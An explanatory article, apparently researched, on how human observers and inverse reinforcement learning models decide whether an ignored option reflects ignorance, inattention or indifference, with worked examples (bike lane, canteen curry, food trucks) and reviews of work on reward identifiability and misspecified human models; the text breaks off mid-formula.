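# Ignorance, inattention or indifference: how observers explain an ignored option and what they infer about values

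## What does it mean to ignore an option out of ignorance, inattention or indifference?

People infer what others want from what they do, and some computer programs now do the same. Both can make mistakes when someone passes up something good or runs into something bad. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who stands in the bike lane while waiting to cross a busy intersection. A naive observer, who assumes that people see what is in front of them and act on it, might conclude that this person is trying to get hit by a bicycle. Most passers-by would guess that the person hasn't realised the strip is a bike lane, or is attending only to the traffic light.

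The agent is the person, animal or machine that acts, and the observer is whoever watches and explains what the agent does. When the agent ignores an option, the observer can attribute this to ignorance, inattention or indifference.

Under *ignorance*, the agent lacked the information that the option or obstacle was there, or had a false belief about it. The person in the lane comes from a town without bike lanes and mistakes the painted strip for pavement. Under *inattention*, the information was available, but the agent did not think of the option or obstacle when planning. This person cycles down the same lane every weekday but today is thinking only about the light. Under *indifference*, the agent considered the option or obstacle but gave it too little weight to change the choice. This person saw the lane, thought about bicycles and decided that a head start across the road was worth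 the risk.

Indifference here is milder than in everyday speech. The third person may well mind being hit, but not enough to step back. That the person wants to be hit is a further claim about their values, and the naive observer reaches it only by unknowingly ruling out ignorance and inattention.

The same explanations apply when people don't claim benefits. Rane and colleagues mention people who don't apply for federal financial support because they don't know they are eligible, and warn against mistaking this for a lack of interest.

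Asking why someone ignored a thing presupposes that it was relevant. People crossing a street ignore hundreds of things, and most need no explanation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a driver who wants to overtake the car ahead while another car is in the passing lane and a third is parked at the roadside. Leaving the car in the passing lane out of the plan could lead to a crash, but leaving out the parked car makes the plan no worse. A thing is therefore relevant if taking it into account would change the agent's best action, given the real situation and the agent's own values.

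That last clause is hard to apply because observers usually don't know the agent's values and fill in their own. When they say that somebody "ignored" an option, they are already guessing that the person had a use for it. A vegetarian who walks past a steakhouse, for example, has not missed anything.

### The parts of a planning model

To state the three readings exactly, researchers start from a model of how an agent plans, usually a Markov decision process. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) used one in *Action understanding as inverse planning* to describe a figure moving through a small grid towards one of three lettered goals.

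The *state* is everything about the situation that bears on the task, which in the grid is the location of the figure, the walls and the goals. The *actions* are what the agent can do. In the grid, it can stay put or step in one of eight directions. The *transitions* give the state that follows each action. Every step in the grid lands where the figure meant it to, but in golf, another of Baker and colleagues' examples, one swing can send the ball to many places, so the transitions are probabilities. The *reward* is a number for how much the agent values what happens. Each step in the grid has a small negative reward (√2 times as large for a diagonal step as for a straight one) until the figure reaches the goal. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Planning means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole course.

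Real agents don't always take the best action, so nearly all these models add a *noisy choice rule*. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the total reward that the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on sensibly from there. Then

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,a'))}$$

The agent is more likely to choose better actions, and the parameter $\beta$ sets how much more likely. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows it comes closer to always picking the best. The rule is old, but its two-option version is still the standard way to train AI systems on human judgments, according to *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026). A person picks the better of two answers, and the developers fit a reward to each answer so that the differences in reward predict the picks. If people split evenly between two answers, the rule implies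 that the answers are about equally good. Xing objects that an even split can also arise when one answer is much better but the difference is hard to spot.

### Running the planner backwards

A planning model goes from goals to actions. An observer needs to go from actions to goals, and Baker and colleagues do this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

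$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment}) \times P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment})$$

The observer takes each goal the agent might have, estimates how likely a planner with that goal would be to act like this, and multiplies that by how plausible the goal was beforehand. This is *inverse planning*. Its machine-learning form, *inverse reinforcement learning*, recovers a whole reward function, whereas Baker and colleagues recover a goal.

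One of their experiments happens to involve an ignored option. A figure walks around the top of a wall that stands between it and two goals, A in the upper right corner and B in the lower right. When the wall is solid, this route suits both goals, and the 16 participants rated them about equally likely while the figure was walking around it. When the wall has a gap, the direct route to B goes through it. Participants who saw the figure pass up the gap rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest steps were consistent with both goals.

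That is good reasoning if the figure knew about the gap and had it in mind. Baker and colleagues assumed that it did. The agent in their model has full perceptual access to its surroundings, so its beliefs match the facts. Without this assumption, the inference is weaker, because a figure that had overlooked the gap would also have walked around the wall on its way to B.

Much of machine learning has kept a similar assumption. According to Banerjee and colleagues, inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes that the agent acts on an accurate and complete picture of the task. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues still count the assumption of a roughly optimal human as a big limitation in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), since people are often still learning the task the program is watching them do.

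### Where each reading sits in the model

Invented numbers for the bike lane illustrate how the readings differ. Suppose the head start is worth 1 to the agent, a bicycle hits one in ten people who stand in the lane (a bad lane), and being hit is worth −50. Standing in the lane then has an expected value of 1 − 0.1 × 50 = −4, compared with 0 for the pavement. Each reading changes a different part of this calculation. The last column applies the noisy choice rule with $\beta = 1$.

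| The agent | The sum it acts on | Value of the lane | Chance of standing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| knows, attends and cares | 1 − 0.1 × 50 | −4 | 2% |
| is ignorant | 1 − 0 × 50 (it believes no bicycle will come) | 1 | 73% |
| is inattentive | 1 (bicycles are not in the sum) | 1 | 73% |
| is indifferent | 1 − 0.1 × 5 (a hit matters little to it) | 0.5 | 62% |

Suppose an observer initially believes that 95% of people care in the ordinary way and 5% are indifferent, and assumes that everybody has seen the lane. After the observer sees the person in the lane once, Bayes' rule gives a 65% probability that the person is indifferent. If the observer allows that one in five of the people who care have missed the lane, that probability drops to 17%. The size of the drop depends on the numbers, but an observer who leaves out ignorance and inattention will always attribute their share of the probability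 to the agent's values.

*Ignorance* is a matter of what the agent believes about the state of the world. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models an agent that assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. The agent updates these probabilities as it observes things and chooses actions by their expected value under its beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are true. The observer can then infer the agent's beliefs along with its goals. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) gives a formula that scores each pairing of a goal with a history of beliefs. At every step, the formula multiplies the probability of the action, given what the agent believed and wanted, by the probability that the world would change as it did and that the agent would come to its next belief.

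*Inattention* sits in the *construal*, the simplified version of the task that the agent plans with. Banerjee and colleagues treat a scene as a set of objects and a construal as a subset of it. The agent works out the best policy for a world that contains only the objects in the subset, and then carries it out in the real one. In their toy driving task, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car costs 100, and a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4. A driver who plans without an ice patch goes straight over it. This driver dislikes crashes exactly as much as one who steers around the ice, so nothing in the reward has changed. (Why people would leave out something that matters is the business of a theory called value-guided construal, which weighs an element's use for the plan against the mental cost of including it.)

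The table gives ignorance and inattention the same number, but inattention needs separate treatment because it can't be reduced to a belief that there are no bicycles. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) sets out economists' proof that an ordinary model of knowledge can't represent it. In such a model, the agent has a single list of possible states and knows whatever is true in all of them. The proof adds three reasonable conditions. First, an agent that is unaware of something doesn't know it, and doesn't know that it doesn't know it. Second, an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular thing. Third, an agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

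Suppose the agent is unaware of the bike lane. By the third condition, it is also unaware of its own unawareness, so by the first, it doesn't know that it doesn't know of this unawareness. But by the second condition, it fails to know of its unawareness in every state, and it knows whatever is true in every state. It therefore knows that it doesn't know of its unawareness, which is a contradiction. So the agents in such a model can't be unaware of anything. To represent something an agent is unaware of, a modeller has to add structure, such as a construal.

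*Indifference* is represented in the reward. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person teaching a robot to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The reward is a weighted sum of features such as the tilt of the cup and its distance from a laptop. If the teacher is indifferent to the laptop, the weight on that distance is close to zero. To model inattention, Merker and colleagues keep every feature in the sum and multiply each weight by a second number for how consistently the teacher attended to that feature. Attention to each feature can therefore vary by degree, whereas Banerjee and colleagues' construals either include an object or leave it out.

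### Where the borders blur

The model treats the readings as separate, but people don't always fit just one. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. When asked how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she is the person in 23-H, but when asked for the name of the person in 23-H, he can't produce it. They also give the puzzle of whether any English word ends in "mt". Many people are stuck for a while, although they have known how to spell "dreamt" since school. Elga and Rayo conclude that explaining what people do requires specifying both what they know and for which purposes they can access it.

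Jack's case counts as inattention by the definitions above, since he has the information, even though he is attending as hard as he can and it doesn't help. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes failing to see that a chess move allowed an easy checkmate, and calls this a problem of access, not ignorance. That seems right, though the problem isn't quite a missing object either, because every piece was in view and the player missed a consequence of the move.

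Ordinary language doesn't help separate ignorance from inattention. Schipper points out that "aware" sometimes means knowing ("I was aware of the red traffic light") and sometimes means taking into account. Rane and colleagues' construals cover both, since their pedestrian "does not know about or is unaware of" the bike lane. Someone who has never conceived of a bike lane is ignorant by definition, but the natural way to model them is to leave the lane out, as one would for an inattentive person.

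It is also unclear when information counts as available. In another of Rane and colleagues' examples, a driver changes lanes without realising that there is a car in the blind spot. The mirrors don't show the car, but a glance over the shoulder would, so the mistake could count as ignorance or inattention. When a surgeon leaves an instrument inside a patient, a lapse of attention leads to a false belief. Not knowing can also be partly a choice, because looking takes effort. In the theory of attention that Xing draws on, an agent looks only as far as the expected benefit justifies.

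### Other explanations

Sometimes none of the three readings is right. The agent may have wanted the option, but not enough to accept what it required, as when the better café is half an hour away. This is close to indifference, since both depend on how one value compares with another. The agent may also have given in to temptation, like the smoker in Evans and colleagues' paper who smokes every day while wishing to quit. Or the agent may have known and cared but been unable to do it. Merker and colleagues note how hard it is to keep a cup level, avoid collisions and stay clear of a laptop all at once.

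Evans and colleagues asked people to explain why a man walked to one donut shop when another branch was closer. One participant wrote that "He did not know there was a closer location", another that he might like the second shop better, and a third that he was on his way to a vegetarian café but gave in to temptation. The researchers sorted the answers into false beliefs, preferences, temptation and "other". They had no category for a man who knew about the nearer shop but didn't think of it.

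In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, Alanqary, Lin and colleagues distinguish three kinds of *random error*: slips of execution, such as dropping a block; plans that don't look far enough ahead, such as leaving the house without the keys; and muddled goals, such as setting out to spell "firey". The basic noisy choice rule treats all three as noise. An observer can always fall back on this rule, because with a low enough $\beta$ no action is very surprising. But Baker and colleagues point out that a low $\beta$ fits most behaviour moderately well and none of it closely.

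## What does each reading say about values, and why can one choice not decide between them?

An office canteen sells sandwiches by the till and curry at a counter round the corner. A worker buys a sandwich. A sandwich (option B) is worth 2 to this worker, and a curry (option A) is worth 4 if the worker likes curry and 0 if not. A colleague sees the purchase and wonders whether to mention the curry.

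An ignorant worker doesn't know that the counter exists. An inattentive worker has walked past it many times but thinks of it at only one lunch in five. An indifferent worker thinks of the curry every day and gets nothing from it. The example assumes that the ignorant and the inattentive worker both like curry.

| Reading | Value of the curry | Chance of curry at the next lunch | Chance after a mention | What a helper should do |
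|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 4 | 0% | 88% | inform |
| Inattention | 4 | 18% | 88% | remind |
| Indifference | 0 | 12% | 12% | leave alone |

The percentages come from the noisy choice rule with $\beta = 1$. A worker who likes curry and has it in mind buys it with probability $e^4/(e^4+e^2) = 0.88$. A worker who gets nothing from it still buys it with probability $e^0/(e^0+e^2) = 0.12$, on a whim or by mistake. The inattentive worker has an 88% chance of buying it at one lunch in five and no chance at the others, which averages to 18%.

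The 4 in the top row is only an assumption. When people don't know about an option, their choices don't show how much they would like it, so an observer who attributes the choice to ignorance should normally keep their earlier estimate.

When nobody mentions the option, the three workers behave much alike. The colleague could watch for a long time before noticing the difference between 0%, 12% and 18%.

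### One sandwich, ten sandwiches and a hint

Suppose the colleague starts by thinking the three readings are equally likely. The ignorant worker passes up the curry with probability 1, the inattentive worker with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.12 = 0.82, and the indifferent worker with probability 0.88. Using Bayes' rule, the colleague divides each of these by their sum, 2.70, and gets a probability of 0.37 for ignorance, 0.30 for inattention and 0.33 for indifference.

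For ten independent lunches, the colleague raises each probability to the tenth power, which gives 1, 0.144 and 0.281, and divides each result by their sum. To account for a hint, the colleague multiplies by the probability of the worker's next action. The expected value of the curry is 4 times the probability that the worker likes it.

| What the colleague has seen | Ignorant | Inattentive | Indifferent | Expected value of the curry |
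|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| one pass | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 2.70 |
| ten independent passes | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| one pass, a mention, then curry | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 3.75 |
| one pass, a mention, then another pass | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

One pass changes the probability of each reading by at most four percentage points, because it was expected under all three and was only 1.2 times as likely under the best-fitting reading as under the worst. The colleague's conclusion after one lunch therefore depends almost entirely on what the colleague believed beforehand.

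Surprisingly, the ten passes raise the estimate of how much the worker likes curry. An indifferent worker who buys curry 12% of the time would probably have bought it at least once in ten passes (a 72% chance), whereas a worker who doesn't know about the counter never would. An observer who assumes the worker has the curry in mind lowers the estimate instead, from the same 2.67 to 0.85 after one pass and practically nothing after ten.

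### What the numbers depend on

The rise to 3.21 depends heavily on the assumption that the ignorant worker likes curry, so it doesn't show that people strongly want what they never buy. If only half of ignorant workers like curry, the probabilities of the three readings stay the same, but the expected value starts at 2.00 and falls to 1.96 after one pass and 1.81 after ten.

The result also depends on how noisy people's choices are. With $\beta = 3$, an indifferent worker almost never buys curry by accident, so ten passes no longer count against indifference. The probability of indifference after ten passes is then 0.47 instead of 0.20, about the same as that of ignorance, at 0.48.

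The calculation also assumes that lunches are independent, so that the inattentive worker has a fresh one-in-five chance of thinking of the curry each time. But attention may be more habitual. If four in five inattentive workers never think of the curry and the fifth always does, a single pass is as likely as before, but after ten passes the probability of inattention is 0.38 instead of 0.10. An observer may therefore learn little more from ten lunches in the same queue, with the same route to the till, than from one.

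These changes weaken the hint less, because it draws all three workers' attention to the curry, so only their tastes can differ. The hint works only if the worker believes the colleague and doesn't buy the curry just to be polite.

### The cost of guessing wrong

If the colleague wrongly decides that the worker doesn't like curry, the worker loses 2 at every lunch where they eat a sandwich instead of curry. This mistake tends to last because the colleague never mentions curry and so never finds out that the worker likes it. If the colleague wrongly decides that the worker would like curry, the worker gets unwanted advice but can tell the colleague so.

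As a rough comparison using the example, mentioning the curry gains the ignorant worker 1.76 on average at the next lunch, the inattentive worker 1.41, and the indifferent worker nothing. After the worker has passed up the curry once, a mention is worth 1.08 in expectation, so the colleague should speak up unless the annoyance outweighs that. If the worker then buys another sandwich, a second reminder is worth only 0.14, because a worker who was ignorant now knows about the curry. With these numbers, a considerate colleague mentions the curry once and doesn't bring it up again.

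Robots that learn from people can make both mistakes. In Merker and colleagues' coffee cup example, a robot that interprets a teacher's uneven distance from the laptop as indifference later carries the cup uncomfortably close to the laptop. But asking people about a long list of mostly irrelevant features tires them and makes their answers worse.

A robot can also perform worse when it wrongly discounts something the person taught well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, simulated a robot that discards what it has learned about any feature it classifies as neglected by the teacher, and then asks questions to relearn it. The robot sometimes misclassified a well-taught feature, such as the cup's height above the table, as neglected. It then chose worse movements than a robot with the correct diagnosis until it had enough answers to replace what it had discarded.

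### Attention multiplied by value

In the canteen, ten lunches did at least separate inattention from indifference a little. In Merker and colleagues' model, where attention multiplies the weight on each feature, they can't do so at all. The probability of a movement $\tau$ is

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ is how much of feature $i$ the movement contains, $\theta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\beta_i$ is the attention it gets. If either $\beta_i$ or $\theta_i$ is zero, the product is zero whatever the other is, so both cases predict each behaviour with the same probability.

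In the canteen, a worker who values curry at 4 but gives it no attention acts as if it were worth 0 × 4 = 0. A worker who gives it full attention but doesn't care for it acts as if it were worth 1 × 0 = 0. Both buy curry 12% of the time, so a colleague who started out thinking the two explanations equally likely would still think so after watching ten thousand lunches. Partial attention causes the same problem, because half attention to something worth 4 leads to the same choices as full attention to something worth 2.

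In the earlier calculation, a worker who wasn't thinking of the curry couldn't buy it. Here, the worker notices the dish but overlooks what is good about it, so can still buy it by chance. Both are reasonable descriptions of inattention, but repeated passes are informative under only one of them. The colleague has to choose between these descriptions before looking at any lunches.

An observer can decide between the readings when attention changes but the value stays the same, as when somebody mentions the curry. Merker and colleagues used this idea to build a robot that asks its teacher about the doubtful features. Models of clicks on search results have the same form, multiplying the chance that a user looked at a result by the result's appeal.

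Beliefs and values are just as hard to separate. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. With 10 situations and 3 possible actions, complete knowledge of someone's behaviour fixes 20 numbers, but by the survey's formula, the rewards, beliefs and patience behind that behaviour involve 321 unknowns.

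Economists usually resolve this ambiguity with assumptions. One is "rational expectations", which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. This rules out ignorance in advance, so economists can infer rewards from choices. They can also make assumptions about rewards and infer beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players which assumes that a server wants to win the game. Given that, and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the direction of the serves shows what the players believe about their chances.

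### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer without such assumptions cannot infer an agent's preferences just by choosing the simplest account that fits its behaviour. They divide an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule for turning a reward into behaviour. Ignorance and inattention belong to the planner, and indifference belongs to the reward.

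Behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward. For any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that turns that reward into that behaviour, namely the planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward. This remains true even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so the problem is harder than the ones economists solve by watching people in several environments. Whatever a helper does with only this evidence, there is some reward the person might have under which the helper's conduct is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

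Next they bring in simplicity, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Three absurd accounts turn out to be about as short as any account can be. In canteen terms, the worker might value nothing at all and follow a fixed rule to buy sandwiches. The worker might value only doing whatever they in fact do, and do it perfectly. Or the worker might hate doing what they do, and unfailingly choose what they hate most. (Rawat and Rust give an economist's counterpart of the worker who values doing whatever they do. Set the reward for each action to the logarithm of its probability, and the model fits the data perfectly.)

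Sensible accounts also have opposites that fit the behaviour equally well. Suppose the worker likes curry and doesn't know about the counter. A second account reverses the sign of every reward, so that the worker loathes curry, and uses a planner that reverses the signs back before planning. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer, so simplicity can't be used to determine whether the worker likes or loathes curry.

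Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to include both the details of human bias and judgments about what is rational. Those details include why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The judgments about what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person.

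This part of the argument is less convincing. Human behaviour is so complicated that a complicated account of it might still be the shortest available. Similar reasoning would count against physics, where one can always replace the laws of nature with a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet few people conclude that physicists can't use Occam's razor. But this objection doesn't affect the mirror image, which is nearly as short as the sensible account, however long that account is.

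Armstrong and Mindermann don't think the problem is hopeless. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply them. People evidently share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

The assumptions can be fairly weak. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit on how far each person falls short of the best they could do. They keep every reward consistent with all the limits, and prove that with enough varied demonstrators this recovers the rewards under which the ideal behaviour is best, even if nobody in the data behaves ideally. The limits have to be true, though. If the colleague assumes that the worker never loses more than 1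 at lunch, the colleague must conclude that the worker doesn't like curry, because a curry-lover who buys a sandwich loses 2. But a worker who has never heard of the counter can lose any amount, depending on what it sells.

Other evidence can also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has two particular cards. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confident manner that he has those two cards. These explanations give her opposite desires and opposite beliefs about who will win. An observer can't tell from the call which is right, but might be able to by looking at how she reached her decision, or by watching her play a hand in which she can see Bob's cards. Armstrong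 and Mindermann add that when the player is human, anyone who reads the evidence this way is already relying on a great many normative assumptions.

### When the observer's model of people is wrong

Small errors in a model of people may do little harm to the values inferred from it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers experts who act on a reward close to the true one, for instance because they are slightly mistaken about the objective or because their choices are more or less random than the program's model predicts. The reward that the program learns then carries over to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour. Ignorance of an option is usually a larger error. The worker who has never heard of the curry acts as if it were worth nothing or less, when it is worth 4.

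Sometimes the observer, rather than the decision-maker, lacks information. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that records of behaviour may omit things the decision-maker could see. If a doctor withholds a drug because of something at the bedside that nobody wrote down, the records make it look as though the doctor places little value on the drug's benefits. Their algorithm estimates how much could be missing, and they applied it to intensive care data.

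A good fit to the observed choices doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is correct. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a program with the wrong model of the agent still arrives at a well-defined reward, which need not be the agent's. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) observe that a false reward is acceptable in a program meant only to imitate someone, if it helps the imitation, but not in one meant to find out what the person wants. They don't expect any model of human behaviour to be free of error outside very narrow domains, so they work out mathematically which departures from the standard models an inference can tolerate.

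For an agent who plans with a simplified picture of the task, Rane and colleagues give a bound on the damage. They compare an observer who allows for the simplified picture with one who doesn't, and ask how differently the behaviour they infer would perform on the real task. The gap is at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, |R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \times \text{mismatch}$$

where $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward, $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) is how much the agent values the next step relative to the present one, and the mismatch is the largest difference between what really follows an action and what the agent plans on. The bound grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but it isn't much use for an option that the agent has left out altogether. If an agent takes an unlocked door for a wall, the mismatch has its maximum value of 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the formula then allows a gap of 180 times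 the largest reward, although no two ways of behaving can differ by more than 20 times.

In their simulation, a walker prefers one goal, but in two of the three mazes it can reach that goal only through shortcuts it doesn't recognise. A program that inferred only rewards concluded, confidently and wrongly, that the walker preferred the goal it visited more often.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when actions vary continuously, the inferred reward can be badly wrong however close the model is to the person. The case it constructs to show this is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected squared error in the reward is at most $2/c$ times the average error in the model, where $c$ measures how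 sharply the likelihood of the person's actions responds to the reward.

Hong and colleagues' experiments fit the optimistic result. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and the program had to infer where the pad was. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the program's model from expert flying towards how the players actually flew, its estimate of the pad's position steadily improved.

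The reassuring condition fails for an ignorant agent. If the worker doesn't know about the curry, making it tastier doesn't change what they buy, so $c$ is zero and there is no bound. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data are enough to identify the reward, which sets aside the ambiguity between attention and value.

Earlier experiments suggest that the wrong kind of explanation does more harm than human error itself. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared programs given an agent's actual bias with programs built to assume ordinary noisy choice. The wrong assumption caused a loss much larger than the differences between biases. In one case, an agent that looks only four steps ahead ignores a better reward because it is too far off to see, and goes to a nearby one instead. The program built to assume noisy choice estimated that the nearby reward was nearly as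 good as the distant one, or better.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied observers who are wrong about which options a person could choose from. In one example, a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they effectively can't judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that doesn't realise this infers that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option, under their true reward, in the set the robot thinks they had, so the robot learns the opposite of what they want. Other errors about the options do much less damage, and Freedman and colleagues suggest that a designer who can't avoid error might deliberately make one of those instead.

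## How do models infer that an agent did not know?

To conclude that an agent didn't know about an option, an observer needs a model in which the agent can be mistaken. In such a model, the agent plans using its *beliefs*, the probabilities it assigns to possible states of the world, and the observer infers the agent's beliefs and desires together.

*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a student who leaves his office to buy lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks serve the campus, which has only two parking spots for them. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot, which may hold the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

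### Planning on a belief

Suppose Korean food is worth 4 to the student, Mexican food 10 and Lebanese food 1, and a look behind the building costs him 2 in extra walking whatever he finds. If he goes straight to the Korean truck, he gets 4. If he looks, he gets 10 when the Mexican truck is there and otherwise comes back for Korean food. Write $p$ for the probability he gives to the Mexican truck being there. Looking is then worth $10p + 4(1-p) - 2$, which is more than 4 if $p$ is above one third. For other values, he should look if

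$$p \times (U_{\text{Mexican}} - U_{\text{Korean}}) > \text{cost of looking}$$

Once he turns the corner, he can see what is in the spot, so updating his belief by Bayes' rule is simple.

The observer runs this calculation in reverse. Suppose the student either likes Mexican food as above or likes it no better than Korean, and either expects the truck ($p = 0.8$) or doubts it ($p = 0.1$). The observer starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25 and uses the noisy choice rule with $\beta = 1$.

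| The student | Chance that he looks | Probability if he looks | Probability if he goes straight to the Korean truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| likes Mexican food and expects the truck | 94% | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| likes Mexican food but doubts the truck is there | 20% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| likes it no better and expects the truck | 12% | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| likes it no better and doubts the truck is there | 12% | 0.09 | 0.34 |

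A student who looks for the Mexican truck probably likes Mexican food and expects to find it. A student who goes straight to the Korean truck almost certainly lacks at least one of these, but the observer can't tell which. If a friend mentions that the student loves Mexican food, the probability that the student doubted the Mexican truck was there rises from 64% to 93%. The observer has to infer beliefs and desires jointly because evidence about one changes the conclusion about the other.

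Baker and colleagues' full model also includes what the agent sees. For a single step, in which the agent sees something, revises its belief from $B_0$ to $B_1$ and acts, the formula is

$$P(B, D, P, S \mid A) \propto P(A \mid B_1, D) \times P(B_1 \mid P, B_0) \times P(P \mid S) \times P(B_0, D, S)$$

where $A$ is the action, $B$ stands for both beliefs, $D$ is the agent's desires, $P$ (inside the brackets) is what it sees, and $S$ is the situation. From left to right, the factors on the right-hand side describe how the agent plans, how it learns, what is in its line of sight, and what the observer thought beforehand.

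### Testing the model on people

Baker and colleagues showed sixteen participants short animations of an agent walking among buildings, with the area it could see marked on the screen. They varied the trucks, the buildings, the starting point and the path. Participants rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had believed about the far spot before setting out. The researchers analysed 73 scenarios and left out five that didn't fit a rational agent, so the results don't show how people explain irrational behaviour.

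In one scenario, the student walks past the Korean truck, finds the Lebanese truck behind the building and turns back. Participants judged that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and that he had expected to find the Mexican truck. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so participants can't have inferred his preferences only from which visible truck he headed towards.

In another scenario, closer to an ignored option, the student goes straight to the Korean truck without looking behind the building. Participants gave similar ratings whether the Lebanese truck was there or the spot was empty. They apparently didn't treat a truck he couldn't see as one he had rejected. They also learned less about him than when he looked, as the calculation above suggests.

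Baker and colleagues compared their model with three rivals. *TrueBelief* assumes that the agent knows where everything is, much like the 2009 model of the figure and the wall. *NoCost* assumes that the agent doesn't mind how far it walks. *MotionHeuristic* ignores mental states and predicts the ratings from whether the agent moves towards or away from each spot. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the average human ratings (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match).

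| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| TrueBelief | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| NoCost | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| MotionHeuristic | 0.62 | 0.77 |

TrueBelief was bound to do badly on beliefs because its agent can't have false ones. Its lower score on desires is more informative. It shows that a model that leaves out the agent's ignorance also gets people's judgments about what the agent wants wrong.

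MotionHeuristic predicted beliefs about as well as the full model. Baker and colleagues reply that its predictions fall mostly into two clusters and miss the finer differences between ratings. MotionHeuristic also had ten weights fitted to the participants' answers. Still, the belief ratings alone don't show that people reason about minds in this task. The case for the full model depends on its predicting both kinds of rating.

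The desire result is also less detailed than it might seem from the number of scenarios, because the 73 scenarios fall into seven types, such as "looks and turns back", and within a type the model's predictions had almost no relation to the desire ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07). Belief ratings did vary with the layout of the buildings, and the model captured some of that variation.

Gurney and Marsella (2026), in *The Theory of Mind Utility*, object that models of this kind generally take beliefs as given, or change them only by changing what the agent can see. In their example, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam can't see inside, so she expects chocolate, unless a friend she trusts has told her to ignore the label. To work out what she believes, an observer needs to know what she was told, when and by whom. The objection is partly unfair, because the food-truck model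 does infer the student's starting belief from his path. But if a colleague had told him that the Mexican truck was coming, a modeller would have to put that into the starting probabilities by hand.

### Donuts, noodles and temptation

A person who passes up an option may also have been tempted by another. Evans and colleagues built a model that considers ignorance, preference and temptation together. It describes an agent by five things:

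$$\theta = (p(s),\, U,\, Y,\, k,\, \alpha)$$

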